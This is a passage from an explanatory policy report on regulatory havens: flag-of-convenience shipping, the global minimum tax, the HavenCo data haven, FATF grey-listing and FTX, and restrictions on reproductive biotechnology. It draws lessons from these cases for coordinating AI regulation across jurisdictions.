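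Inspectors carried out 16,474 ship inspections in 2025, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). They found defects in 60% of the inspections, detained ships 688 times and banned 19 ships.

| Flag | Inspections in 2025 | Detentions | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 364 | 6 | 1.6% |
| Marshall Islands | 1,657 | 55 | 3.3% |
| Greece | 168 | 6 | 3.6% |
| **All flags** | **16,474** | **688** | **4.2%** |
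| Liberia | 2,221 | 105 | 4.7% |
| Panama | 1,891 | 103 | 5.4% |
| Comoros | 89 | 21 | 23.6% |
| Cameroon | 35 | 12 | 34.3% |

The three giant registers perform about as well as the average, and all three are on the organisation's white list of good performers. The Marshall Islands does slightly better than Greece. The five largest open registers also do well in industry figures, with at most one bad mark each on 19 criteria, according to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026). Small registers have the worst rates.

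Port inspections probably helped, because they give a large register a reason to police its own ships. Only ships with a white-listed flag can qualify as low-risk, so owners of ships with a bad flag lose time in port. But the figures do not prove that inspections caused the improvement. Inspectors concentrate on risky ships, so the rates do not describe the whole fleet, and insurers and better technology may also have made shipping safer.

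The problem is not solved. The detention rate under the Paris Memorandum was 3.0% in 2019. Around the Black Sea, it reached 9.07% in 2025, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. The Asia-Pacific rate fell as inspectors there made a record 35,546 checks, according to the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*.

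Port control works best on owners who need lawful trade, and some ships now evade it altogether. The Paris MoU warns of substandard ships that pass along members' coasts without calling at a port, and of ships with false flags and fraudulent certificates. Sanctions have encouraged this, because the operators of a "shadow fleet" carrying forbidden cargo have good reason to avoid inspectors.

### AI rules as a game

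Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, apply similar reasoning to AI, modeling regulation as a game in which governments and companies take turns. A government first decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad that affects its residents. Finally, a company may leave the market.

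Whether a developer complies, evades or leaves depends on the value of the market, the cost of compliance and the expected fine for evasion. Suppose a country's market is worth $500 million a year to a developer, complying with the country's rules costs $200 million a year, and the fine for evasion is $1 billion. If the regulator catches 10% of evaders each year, the expected fine is $100 million and evasion is cheaper. If it catches 30%, the expected fine is $300 million and the developer complies. If compliance cost $600 million and the expected fine exceeded $500 million, the developer would leave.

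Leaving protects the country's residents from a bad product, but the country loses much of its influence over what the developer builds elsewhere.

When many countries regulate at once, Lancieri and colleagues expect one of four results. Countries may keep different rules and accept some evasion, or they may harmonise their rules. One large market may in effect set the rules for everyone, as with USB-C. Or countries may insist on separate regimes, so that companies have to build separate products or abandon some markets. Tolerating differences leaves room for arbitrage, but closing every gap splits the market.

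In mid-2025 the three authors predicted fragmentation, with some cooperation between allies. They doubted that the EU's AI Act would set a world standard, noting that Meta and Apple had delayed or withheld AI models in Europe. They also warned that companies might persuade governments to harmonise on weak rules. The model shows why a permissive large country matters so much, though it does not estimate how likely each result is. The authors thought the Trump administration's looser AI policy might encourage companies to move to the United States.

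### What decides whether standards rise or fall

A race to the bottom is most likely when a rule costs firms more than moving would, and governments want the business enough to change the rule. If the rule is a ban, frontier AI may meet these conditions better than most factories do, although its data centres are hard to move.

Competition can lower safety standards further when the harm falls outside the jurisdiction that sets them. A government whose own voters are harmed has a reason to stop lowering standards at some point, but one of 10,000 small jurisdictions has almost none if the harm falls on people elsewhere.

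Other countries can push standards back up if they control something the firm needs. Shipowners need ports, and Apple needs European customers. One jurisdiction with 0.01% of the world's customers has very little to withhold, so a developer would rather leave its market than comply. Small jurisdictions would have to pool their markets, as the members of the Paris Memorandum pool their ports, and each would have to resist offering easier access than its neighbours.

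European ports agreed to broad inspections only after a disaster, but those inspections could still make later ships safer. If AI caused irreversible harm, agreeing on safeguards afterward would be too late.

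## What do tax havens and the global minimum tax show about coordination?

Port inspectors reduced the advantage of a lax flag. Tax officials have tried to go further by making a haven's low tax rate nearly worthless to the companies that use it. Since 2024, a group of countries has applied a minimum tax of 15% to the profits of large multinationals, and a small haven usually gains nothing by staying out. In January 2026, however, the governments behind the tax exempted American companies from two of its three charges.

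### How companies shift profits

A multinational is legally a collection of separate firms that trade with one another, often at prices the group chooses. Suppose a drug company makes €40 million a year in Germany. It transfers its patent to a subsidiary in Bermuda, which charges the German subsidiary €35 million a year to use it. Germany can now tax only €5 million, although the laboratory, staff and patients have not moved.

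*Global profit shifting, 1975–2023* (Gidron, Wier and Zucman, 2026) describes three methods, one of which is royalties. A group can also have its subsidiary in a high-tax country sell goods too cheaply to one in a haven, or buy from it at an inflated price. Or the haven subsidiary can lend money to the high-tax one, which deducts the interest from its taxable profit. The arm's-length principle is the legal defence against these methods, and it requires related firms to charge each other what unrelated firms would. Tax agencies struggle to enforce it because they have too few staff to check the prices, and it is often unclear what an unrelated firm would pay for a unique patent.

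Companies do not report how much profit they shift, so economists estimate it by comparing profits with wages. In 2015 foreign-owned firms in Ireland made about €8 of profit for every €1 they paid their workers, while local firms made about €0.50. The method assumes that without shifting, both groups would have the same ratio. If a foreign-owned firm pays €10 million in wages and reports €80 million in profit, economists would count €75 million as shifted. By 2023 the ratio for foreign-owned firms had dropped to 6.67 in Ireland but risen from about 4.5 to 5.71 in Luxembourg. Outside the havens, foreign-owned firms are slightly less profitable than local ones.

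Earlier work by Thomas Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman found that differences in industry, capital and research spending could not explain the gap in profitability between foreign and local firms. The gap therefore does not arise merely from comparing businesses as different as a foreign software company in Dublin and an Irish building firm. A separate set of data supports this. Unusually large royalties, fees and interest payments into havens came to $649 billion in 2015, close to the $616 billion of excess profit estimated using the wage method.

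On this measure, the share of companies' foreign profits (those booked outside their home country) that went to havens rose from 4% in 1975 to 36% in 2015. In 2023 it was 34%, or $1.04 trillion, and this shifting cost governments about 8% of the corporate tax they collected. The figures before 2015 are rougher because they assume that American companies always did about half of the shifting. Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore received nearly half of the 2023 total, which fits the earlier finding that successful havens tend to be well governed.

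The small decline since 2015 comes entirely from American companies. A US law passed in December 2017 cut the federal corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% and put a minimum tax on some foreign income. American companies were then shifting more than 50% of their foreign profits, and by 2023 that share had fallen to 41%. Among companies from other countries, the share rose from 27% to 31%.

That makes it hard to give much credit to the international campaign that began in 2015, which mainly tried to enforce the arm's-length principle more strictly. Gidron and colleagues think the campaign and the American law together had some effect, since the global share would have passed 40% if the earlier trend had continued. But they also cite research suggesting that stricter price checks mostly created more work for tax advisers. Companies had a reason to look for other ways to move profit to havens as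 long as doing so saved them money.

### How the minimum tax works

The minimum tax leaves companies free to book profits in a haven but removes most of the reward. More than 135 governments agreed on it in October 2021. They negotiated through the Inclusive Framework, a forum run by the G20 and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The tax covers groups with annual revenue above €750 million and looks at each jurisdiction separately. If a group pays less than 15% on its profits in any one of them, some government can charge the difference:

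top-up tax = (15% − effective tax rate) × (profit − exclusion)

The exclusion protects part of the profit that comes from real activity, such as a factory and its workers. Suppose a subsidiary in a haven earns 100 and pays 3% in tax, and the exclusion is 20. The top-up rate is 12%, which applies to the remaining 80, so the group owes another 9.6 and its total bill is 12.6. Koch, Ostermann and Spengel (2026), in *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation*, explain who can collect the 9.6:

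1. The haven has the first claim, if it has a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it does not, the country where the group has its ultimate parent company can charge the parent. The official name for this parent rule is the Income Inclusion Rule.
3. If the parent's country does not act either, other countries where the group operates can collect the money and divide it according to how much of the group's activity each one has. This is the Undertaxed Profits Rule, the backstop of the system.

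The table shows what happens to the same 100 of profit under different choices.

| Who has adopted a charge | Haven collects | Other governments collect | Group pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The haven | 12.6 | 0 | 12.6 |
| The parent's country, but not the haven | 3 | 9.6 | 12.6 |
| Only third countries where the group operates | 3 | 9.6 | 12.6 |
| Nobody | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The group pays 12.6 if any of these governments acts, so a haven that refuses to join attracts no extra business and lets another government collect 9.6. In the earlier game between two regulators, each did better by being lax whatever the other did, but here a government does better by being lax only if all the others are lax too.

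Ireland has adopted all three charges but kept its ordinary rate of 12.5%, which smaller companies still pay. The government expects the top-up tax to bring in €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

A haven can still lose revenue under the minimum tax. In the example, it used to collect 3 on every 100 of profit and can now collect 12.6, but some of the profit will leave because the haven's tax advantage is smaller. If more than about 76% of the profit leaves, the haven collects less than it did before. Chen and Sun (2024), in *The Global Minimum Tax, Investment Incentives and Asymmetric Tax Competition*, find a similar ambiguity in a formal model with one large and one small country. The large country benefits, while the small one may gain or lose revenue.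 With tax rates fixed, the small country loses revenue if profits are cheap to shift.

The global minimum tax could reach havens without their support. Members of the Inclusive Framework need not adopt the tax, but they have agreed to accept other members' use of it, according to the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026). Of the 14 jurisdictions that had a corporate tax rate of zero in 2021, 12 appear in that year's joint statement. Vanuatu does not, but a company booking profits there faces the same tax calculation.

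### Who has adopted it

Published counts range from 37 jurisdictions to more than 60, mostly because they measure different things.

| What counts as adoption | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| At least one of the three charges in national law by 2026 | 63 |
| A domestic top-up tax that had completed the OECD's qualification process by May 2026 | 50 |
| A parent rule that had completed the process by May 2026 | 44 |
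| A qualified domestic top-up tax or parent rule in force for 2024 | 37 |

The figure of 63 comes from Koch and colleagues, who examined 223 tax systems and had data on adoption for 218. It matches the "more than 60" that Thomas reported for Reuters in July 2026, and it is the best answer if "adopted" means having any part of the tax in national law. RegFollower (2026), a regulatory news service, reported the three lower figures from the OECD's register. The OECD's *Central record of legislation with transitional qualified status* explains that a law can be missing from that register because the government has not finished the paperwork. The count of 37 also leaves out Cyprus, which is outside the Inclusive Framework, so KPMG's *OECD clarifies GIR central filing* (2026) advises companies to follow Cyprus's position separately.

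Adoption of the three rules is uneven. Of the 218 jurisdictions, 62 have the domestic top-up tax, 47 the parent rule and 33 the backstop, while 155, including the United States, China and India, have none. Europe accounts for 26 of the 33 backstops, largely because an EU directive requires most members to have one.

Havens have mostly adopted the part of the global minimum tax that brings them revenue. Of the 22 havens that Koch and colleagues identify, 14 have a domestic top-up tax but only five have the backstop. The Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands have adopted no part of the minimum tax and still have no corporate income tax.

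The pattern supports the idea that havens join when another government would otherwise collect the tax. In a sample of 104 countries, Koch and colleagues found that a country was 7.7 percentage points more likely to have a domestic top-up tax when the share of its ten largest foreign investors with a parent rule was 10 percentage points higher. This is a correlation, and the backstop showed no similar effect, but it is what one would expect from the table of payoffs.

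The race to lower tax rates also seems to have paused. The average rate in OECD countries fell from 24.7% in 2015 to 23.3% in 2021, then rose to 24.2% by 2025. In the havens, it rose from 13.3% to 14.6% between 2021 and 2025. Government debt from the pandemic may explain part of this.

### Competition by other means

Governments that can no longer attract large companies with a low tax rate have started to offer them money in other ways. The minimum tax rules make this possible because they treat some tax credits more favorably than an ordinary tax cut.

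Suppose a company earns 100 and pays 15 in tax, and the host government wants to give 10 of it back. If the host cuts the tax bill by 10, the company's effective rate drops to 5% and another government may collect the missing 10. But the host can offer a refundable credit, which the company can take in cash if it owes too little tax to use it. The rules count such a credit as income, so the effective rate is 15 divided by 110, or 13.6%. Ignoring the exclusion, the top-up is then 1.5, and the company keeps 8.5 of the 10.

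Koch and colleagues list Barbados, Belgium, Brazil, Hungary, Ireland, Israel, the Netherlands and Singapore among the countries that have introduced or redesigned tax credits to fit the minimum tax rules. In 2025, Bermuda raised its corporate tax from zero to 15%, but only for large multinationals. That year it also passed a law creating new tax credits, including one aimed mainly at insurers.

These credits usually depend on wages or investment, so a shell company with no staff gets little from them. That is an improvement for tax policy, because havens now have to compete for real business instead of paper profits. The same shift would not help with a hazardous technology, because the real business is the activity other countries want to stop.

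### The American exemption

The United States already taxed its companies' foreign income under its own rules, and objected to other governments adding a second layer of tax. In June 2025 the G7, a group of large rich economies, agreed to let the two systems coexist. The G20 then asked the Inclusive Framework to work out how, according to the Government of Ireland's *OECD Side-by-Side Agreement Statement* (2026). Members adopted the resulting "side-by-side" package on 5 January 2026.

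Under this deal, a group whose ultimate parent is in a qualifying country owes nothing under the parent rule or the backstop on its domestic or foreign profits. To qualify, a country needs a corporate tax rate of at least 20%, a 15% minimum tax at home and a broad tax on its companies' foreign income. There must also be no material risk that its companies as a whole end up paying less than 15%, at home or abroad. So far only the United States has this status.

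The only top-up tax American groups must still pay is the haven's own domestic one, where it exists. If a haven has none and the parent is American, nobody now collects the 9.6 from the earlier example, apart from anything the United States charges under its own law. This is close to the last row of the table, the only row in which refusing to join makes a haven more attractive.

A haven cannot solve this problem by taxing every group except the American ones, because the OECD recognises a domestic top-up tax only if it treats all groups alike. Suppose American groups would move their profits elsewhere if the haven adopted the tax, while other groups would stay because they owe 12.6 either way. Using the same numbers, refusing the tax raises 3 on every 100 of profit, and adopting it raises 12.6 on every 100 that remains. Refusing raises more only if American groups supply more than about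 76% of the profit, so the exemption matters most for havens that depend heavily on American companies.

Critics say the American system is a poor substitute. The FACT Coalition, a group that campaigns against tax avoidance, points out that the American system applies a rate of 12.6% to 14% to a company's foreign income as a whole. A company that earns 100 in a country with a 30% tax and 100 in a haven with no tax has paid 15% on average, so it would generally owe no more. The global rules would apply to the haven profit separately, adding up to 15 in tax.

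On the other hand, American companies are the ones whose profit shifting fell after 2018. This suggests that the US rules, together with a lower tax rate at home, had some effect. But American companies still shift 41% of their foreign profits, well above the 31% for companies from other countries.

The exemption may also spread. An OECD official confirmed that other countries can seek the same status, and they can apply in 2027 or 2028, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Beside US Can Seek Own Version of Global Minimum Tax* (2026). The Inclusive Framework has promised to review the deal by 2029 and to act if it finds, for instance, that much more profit is moving to low-tax places without a domestic top-up tax. Governments are still writing the exemption into national law, and Sweden's parliament approved it only on 25 November 2026, according to the *Pillar Two Developments Tracker*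 (2026).

### How much the tax raises

The OECD's forecasts of extra revenue have come down.

| Estimate | Extra revenue per year | Share of corporate tax revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 forecast | $155–192 billion | 6.5–8.1% | Model, before the American exemption |
| July 2026 forecast | $91–155 billion | 3.2–5.4% | Updated model, including the exemption |
| July 2026 estimate for 2024 | $90–124 billion | 2.4–3.4% | Companies' published accounts |

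The higher forecast is from the OECD's *The Global Minimum Tax and the Taxation of MNE Profit* (2024). EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026) gives the newer one and a prediction that profit shifting will fall by 22.6% to 44.6%. The low end of the revenue forecast dropped by 41% and the high end by 19%. The exemption cannot explain the whole drop, because the OECD (2026) also used newer data, a better model and actual adoption of the tax. The percentages in different rows are not comparable because the dollar figures imply three different totals for the world's corporate tax revenue.

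*MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax* estimated the tax's effect in 2024 by comparing companies just above the €750 million threshold with companies just below it. Effective tax rates rose by one to two percentage points among covered companies, with no statistically significant fall in their investment or employment. This is good evidence that the tax changed what companies pay, but one year is too short to show where they will build their next factories.

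The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours low taxes, complains in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points* that the revenue figure shrinks with every publication. Part of the shortfall arose because fewer countries had adopted the tax in 2024 and the backstop did not begin until 2025. But the 2024 accounts also predate the American exemption, which could hold down revenue in later years.

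### Small defectors and large ones

The minimum tax works without most jurisdictions. Tax collection is a summation problem, so partial adoption still raises money, whereas a ban on something catastrophic might be useless if 155 of 218 jurisdictions refused to join. It also helps that the minimum tax's participants include the home countries of many large companies and many of the markets where they operate. A company can move its patent to the Cayman Islands, but its parent company, shops and customers are much harder to move, and other governments can tax those.

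The backstop can only charge a group that operates in a country that has adopted it, so it has no leverage over a business with nothing outside the haven. Tax officials elsewhere could not bill a small AI developer whose staff, computers and owners were all in one permissive state. A similar rule for AI would therefore have to rely on something else the developer needs.

The contrast between Vanuatu and the United States is more troubling. Other governments could tax the profits that companies book in Vanuatu without its agreement. Doing the same to American groups would have meant a dispute with the United States, whose companies are responsible for about half of all profit shifting, so the other governments accepted an exemption. The United States offered its own minimum tax in return, so this was not outright defection, but no small haven could have obtained the same terms.

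Large countries looked safer in the earlier hosting example only because the gain stayed at $1 billion. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so at the same level of risk its share of the expected harm would be $4 billion. A leading position in AI could easily be worth more than that. A coalition that can discipline every small haven may therefore fail if one large country wants the dangerous activity for itself.

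Dividing the world into thousands of small jurisdictions would remove both the great power that can demand an exemption and the large tax authorities that make refusal pointless. Europe's experience suggests a partial answer, since an EU directive produced the densest adoption anywhere, and most of the members it binds are fairly small. Small jurisdictions can apply this kind of pressure if they have already given a common body the power to commit them.

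A tax can succeed even if some avoidance continues. If the minimum tax cuts profit shifting by 45%, the top of the OECD's range, governments will have gained a great deal of money and can try to collect more later. But a limit that stopped 45% of the projects capable of starting a pandemic would leave the world exposed to the rest.

Tax officials also don't need to act quickly. A European Commission committee proposed a minimum corporate tax rate for Europe in 1992, companies first became liable for the global minimum tax in 2024, and they had until 30 June 2026 to file their returns for that year. If a return shows that a company paid too little in 2024, a government can still bill it, but no one can undo the release of a pathogen 18 months later.

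## What became of data havens, and how are offshore finance centres policed?

The minimum tax cannot reach a business that has nothing outside its haven. In 2000, a start-up called HavenCo tried to run almost such a business on an old gun platform in the North Sea. HavenCo was a data haven, a place with good computer infrastructure and very permissive law, where people can store or publish material that would be illegal at home.

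Data havens first raised concerns about privacy. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) traces the idea to the 1970s, when countries started to regulate databases of personal information and some companies shipped their computers and tapes to places with looser rules. An association of German detective agencies, for example, decided to move its database to Luxembourg. By the 1990s, programmers who distrusted governments had taken up the idea as a way to protect free speech.

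### HavenCo on Sealand

The platform measures 120 by 50 feet and stands seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a pirate radio broadcaster, occupied it in the 1960s and declared it the Principality of Sealand. A British court acquitted him of firearms charges in 1968 because the platform was outside British waters, but neither Britain nor the United States recognised Sealand as a state. HavenCo's founders, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, had ruled out the Caribbean island of Anguilla, where gambling and pornography were illegal and a court could shut a company down.

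HavenCo rented out space on servers that were supposedly beyond the reach of foreign courts. Its founders expected the typical customer to be a company shielding its records from subpoenas. They prohibited spam, hacking, child pornography and laundering drug money, and allowed nearly everything else. In their business plan, they estimated that annual revenue could reach $65 million by the end of the third year. But HavenCo attracted about ten customers, most of them gambling sites.

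One reason is that moving data offshore did little to protect a company that stayed onshore. A court can order a company to produce any records it controls, wherever the server is, and jail executives who refuse. One HavenCo customer, which sold unauthorised accelerators for IBM computers, still ended up in a lawsuit with IBM that was settled in 2005. Casinos usually had to incorporate in a country to take payments there, and once they had, they tended to rent servers there too.

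Other potential customers had cheaper options. Lackey estimated that hosting on Sealand cost ten times as much as comparable hosting on land. Professional criminals could rent servers with stolen credit cards or hijack other people's computers. People who wanted to share films and music illegally could use software such as Napster to send files directly to one another.

HavenCo also depended on outsiders for almost everything it used:

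- **Network links:** The fibre-optic cable to England was late, and the company providing service through it later went bankrupt, which caused a two-month outage. The backup satellite link was about as fast as a good home connection of the time.
- **Staff:** Hastings left within months of the launch. Lackey stayed and put $40,000 of personal credit into the company.
- **Physical safety:** When the platform caught fire in 2006, a British rescue helicopter and a firefighting tug came to help.
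- **The host:** The Bates family controlled the platform and could overrule HavenCo or expel its staff.

The last of these dependencies, on Sealand's rulers, did the most damage. HavenCo had dismissed this danger in its business plan, reasoning that a company occupying the platform would control it. In 2002 the ruling family rejected a customer's plan to stream films, fearing that the United States would press Britain to act against Sealand. That November the family agreed to take over HavenCo and pay its debts. By Lackey's account, they broke the agreement within days, locked him out and in effect nationalised the company. Bates's son Michael disputes this, saying he also put a lot of time and effort into HavenCo and got almost nothing back. HavenCo's website went offline in 2008.

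Britain never had to raid or blockade Sealand. Grimmelmann calls HavenCo's failure overdetermined in his blog post *And We Are Live at Ars Technica* (Laboratorium, 2012), so no single cause should be blamed. But HavenCo's quarrel with the Bates family fits Dharmapala and Hines's finding that successful tax havens are unusually well governed. HavenCo needed a government too weak to regulate it but strong enough to guarantee its property, and Sealand had no independent court to enforce a contract against its ruler.

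The more durable data havens were large, ordinary countries. The Tibetan government in exile, the only HavenCo client whose name the company had publicly confirmed, had moved its website to a company in Arkansas by 2012. American law protects hate speech that much of Europe bans, and many European countries allowed online gambling that the United States restricted, so publishers and casinos could use cheap commercial servers on whichever side of the Atlantic suited them. These countries lasted as havens because they had good courts, many network connections and plenty of lawful business, and because their governments were defending their own laws rather than selling exemptions from other countries' laws.

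### How the Financial Action Task Force works

Offshore banks have survived much better than HavenCo, but they too depend on outsiders. Money in a Caribbean account is of little use if no bank elsewhere will accept a payment from it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded to fight money laundering, uses this dependence to put pressure on governments. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, describe how the process works:

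1. The FATF sets common standards, known as its recommendations, for preventing money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It has 38 member countries and territories, but its wider network covers more than 200 jurisdictions, according to FATF (2026).
2. A team of about five experts from other countries evaluates each jurisdiction. They study its laws, visit for about ten working days and then spend at least 27 weeks finishing a report and discussing it with the government. The FATF's full meeting, or plenary, decides the final text.
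3. Three times a year, the FATF publishes two lists. The "grey list" names jurisdictions that have serious weaknesses but have promised to fix them. The "black list" names those that have made too little progress or will not cooperate.
4. Banks then decide how to treat the listed jurisdictions. Many use automated risk ratings, which they typically update only when the official list comes out. They may ask for more documents, monitor payments more closely or close correspondent accounts, which banks hold with one another to move money across borders.

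Banks pull back from grey-listed countries because their own regulators can punish them for handling dirty money, even though grey-listing does not formally restrict any transaction. If a bank earns $2 million a year from a small country and sees a 1% annual chance of a $500 million fine, the expected fine is $5 million a year, so the bank does better to leave even if nearly all its customers there are honest. Governments encourage this caution. After the October 2026 update, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit told American institutions to consider the FATF's position when reviewing their policies (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026).

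The black list, which had only three countries in October 2026, brings stricter measures. The FATF asks all jurisdictions to take countermeasures against two of them, Iran and North Korea, and to apply extra checks to business with the third, Myanmar.

### What listing achieves

Lagarda and Verastegui measured the effect of grey-listing with data on 86 countries, 45 of which the FATF had listed at some point. Banks often react to bad news during the evaluation, before a listing, so the researchers both estimated the average change in the quarters around a listing and looked for a sudden drop at the date of publication.

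Banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP around the time the FATF listed a country, with a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at publication. Outflows changed less. After the FATF removed a country from the list, only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows came back, probably because banks are slow to reopen relationships they have closed.

Earlier estimates vary widely. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, also found a large reduction in inflows, and White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing* puts that reduction at 7.6% of GDP. A 2009 study of 38 tax havens by Robert Kudrle found little sign that listing changed their share of world finance. Lagarda and Verastegui argue that annual data like Kudrle's can hide short-term effects. But their results show that the losses are concentrated in emerging and developing economies,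 so listing may hurt a poor country with weak institutions more than a rich haven that is skilled at laundering money.

Some rich havens do respond to being listed. The FATF put Monaco on its grey list in June 2024 and removed it on 30 October 2026. Between those dates, Monaco toughened its penalties, gave investigators and courts more resources and seized more suspected criminal assets, according to Brodie (2026), in *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*. Monaco was still on the European Union's separate list of high-risk countries. The British Virgin Islands have moved more slowly. They appear in the FATF's February grey list, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), and were not among the places it removed in June or October.

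However, legal reform and lost capital do not show that crime has fallen. Lagarda and Verastegui say they did not measure whether laundering fell, and they warn that some money may move from banks to informal transfer systems and stablecoins, which are crypto tokens pegged to ordinary currencies. *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), by GCFFC, a coalition of public authorities, banks and campaigners, concludes that compliance costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, yet the authorities record few confiscations and nobody measures how much crime the system prevents. Fraud, drug trafficking and sanctions evasion now share the same criminal service providers.

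Size matters here, as it did for the minimum tax. The FATF evaluates powerful members too, and its experts visited the United States in March 2026, according to FATF (2026). But foreign banks can stop doing business with Monaco more easily than with the United States, which issues the dollar. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but still has not put it on the black list.

### Crypto exchanges and FTX

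Crypto exchanges can move more easily than banks because they can serve customers worldwide through a website and need few local branches. FATF's *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Offshore Virtual Asset Service Providers (oVASPs)* (2026) describes how criminals use gaps in the supervision of these firms for large-scale fraud and money laundering. One remedy is for a jurisdiction to require any crypto firm active there to obtain a licence or register, wherever the firm is based. Only 46% of jurisdictions have so far made this a condition of market access (Starr, 2026).

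FTX showed how a haven's supervision can fail customers elsewhere. In 2021 the exchange, then one of the largest in the world, moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to the Bahamas, which had recently passed a law to attract crypto firms. Bahamian supervisors did not stop FTX from passing customers' deposits to Alameda Research, a trading firm that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned. When customers around the world rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, FTX was about $8 billion short. Sophisticated American investors had also missed the fraud, so lax supervision is only part of the explanation.

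Bahamian police arrested Bankman-Fried in December 2022 at the request of the United States, and the Bahamas extradited him that month. A New York jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. American prosecutors could build a case because FTX had American investors and lenders, and because several of Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues pleaded guilty and testified. An American bankruptcy court later approved a plan to repay most customers the dollar value their accounts had when FTX collapsed.

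### What gives outsiders a hold

Outsiders could act against HavenCo's customers, offshore banks and FTX because each still needed something from abroad. The table compares them with peer-to-peer file sharing, which helped make HavenCo unnecessary.

| Activity | What it needs from outside | Who can interrupt it | Can others repair the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data haven | Network links, supplies, paying customers | Internet providers and customers' home courts | Sometimes, but not once secrets are public |
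| Offshore bank | Correspondent accounts | Foreign banks and their regulators | Partly, if investigators find the money |
| Offshore crypto exchange | Customers, investors, links to ordinary banks | Licensing authorities, banks and foreign courts | Partly |
| Copied file | Almost nothing after the first download | No single company or government | No |

Outsiders have the most control over a haven when it continually needs something that only a few suppliers can provide, and those suppliers have more to lose elsewhere. Thousands of companies can host a website, but far fewer banks can clear dollars, and a large bank will not risk its American business for one small haven. Outsiders must also be able to recognise the activity they want to stop. A bank can see who sent a payment, though not always where the money came from, while a host whose customers encrypt everything may not know what is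 on its servers.

Like an offshore exchange, an AI company that sells access to a model from a haven needs customers and a way to collect their money. A stolen or published model is more like the copied file. A developer training a model in secret falls between the two. It may have no customers whom foreign courts can question, but it still needs chips, electricity and skilled staff, so outsiders would have to watch those instead of payments.

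Even strong leverage over a haven can work too slowly to prevent irreversible harm. Monaco spent more than two years on the grey list, and American prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried only after the deposits were gone.

The FATF can apply this kind of pressure effectively without every government's agreement, because most of the banks that others depend on are in its members' territory. Havens would not stop needing those banks just because the world was divided into thousands of jurisdictions. But each new jurisdiction that contained a major bank could let it ignore the lists, and the other jurisdictions would then have to be willing to cut that bank off too.

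## Does restricted biotechnology move to permissive countries?

Reproductive medicine should move easily to permissive countries. An offshore bank needs other banks to accept its payments, but a fertility clinic can operate with a laboratory, trained staff and patients who can afford the flight. Since December 2015, the United States has blocked mitochondrial donation and embryo editing, two ways of changing the genes a child inherits, so doctors and companies have had more than a decade to take them elsewhere.

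### The two techniques and the law

Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers. Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues (2025) report in *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* that faults in this DNA cause disease in about 1 in 5,000 births. In mitochondrial donation, an embryologist moves the mother's nuclear DNA, which holds nearly all her genes, into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria and no nuclear DNA of its own. The transfer takes place either before fertilisation (spindle transfer) or just after (pronuclear transfer). The child has nuclear DNA from two parents and mitochondrial DNA mostly from the donor.

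Embryo editing changes an embryo's nuclear DNA, usually with CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen sequence so that scientists can rewrite it as the cell repairs the cut. An edit made early enough can reach every cell, including those that later become eggs or sperm. The child may then pass the edit on, which is why scientists also call embryo editing germline editing.

CRISPR sometimes cuts in the wrong place and often edits only some of an embryo's cells. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that a laboratory can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so a good result does not prove that the rest of the embryo is sound.

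| Country | Mitochondrial donation | Pregnancy from an edited embryo |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Blocked | Blocked |
| United Kingdom | Legal since 2015 to avoid serious mitochondrial disease, with approval for each patient | Illegal, though scientists can edit embryos for research under licence |
| Australia | Legal since 2022 under licence | Illegal |
| China | Banned as a fertility treatment since 2003 | A crime since 2021 |

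The American ban is indirect. The Stanford law professor Henry Greely explains in KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies* that no federal statute forbids editing a human embryo in a dish, and that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gains authority only when someone puts the embryo into a patient. A clinic would then need the FDA's permission for a trial. But a clause, or rider, that Congress attaches to its annual spending bills stops the FDA from considering any application involving a heritable genetic change. The rider also covers mitochondrial donation, according to the health-care research firm Advisory Board (2019).

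### From New York to Guadalajara

In September 2016 news broke that a team led by John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, had produced the first baby from spindle transfer. The mother carried a mutation that causes Leigh syndrome, a severe neurological disease. She had lost two children to it and had four miscarriages. The team rebuilt and fertilised five eggs, and four grew into embryos about five days old. According to *Three-parent babies*, a review of the technique, only one embryo had normal chromosomes, and it became a healthy boy.

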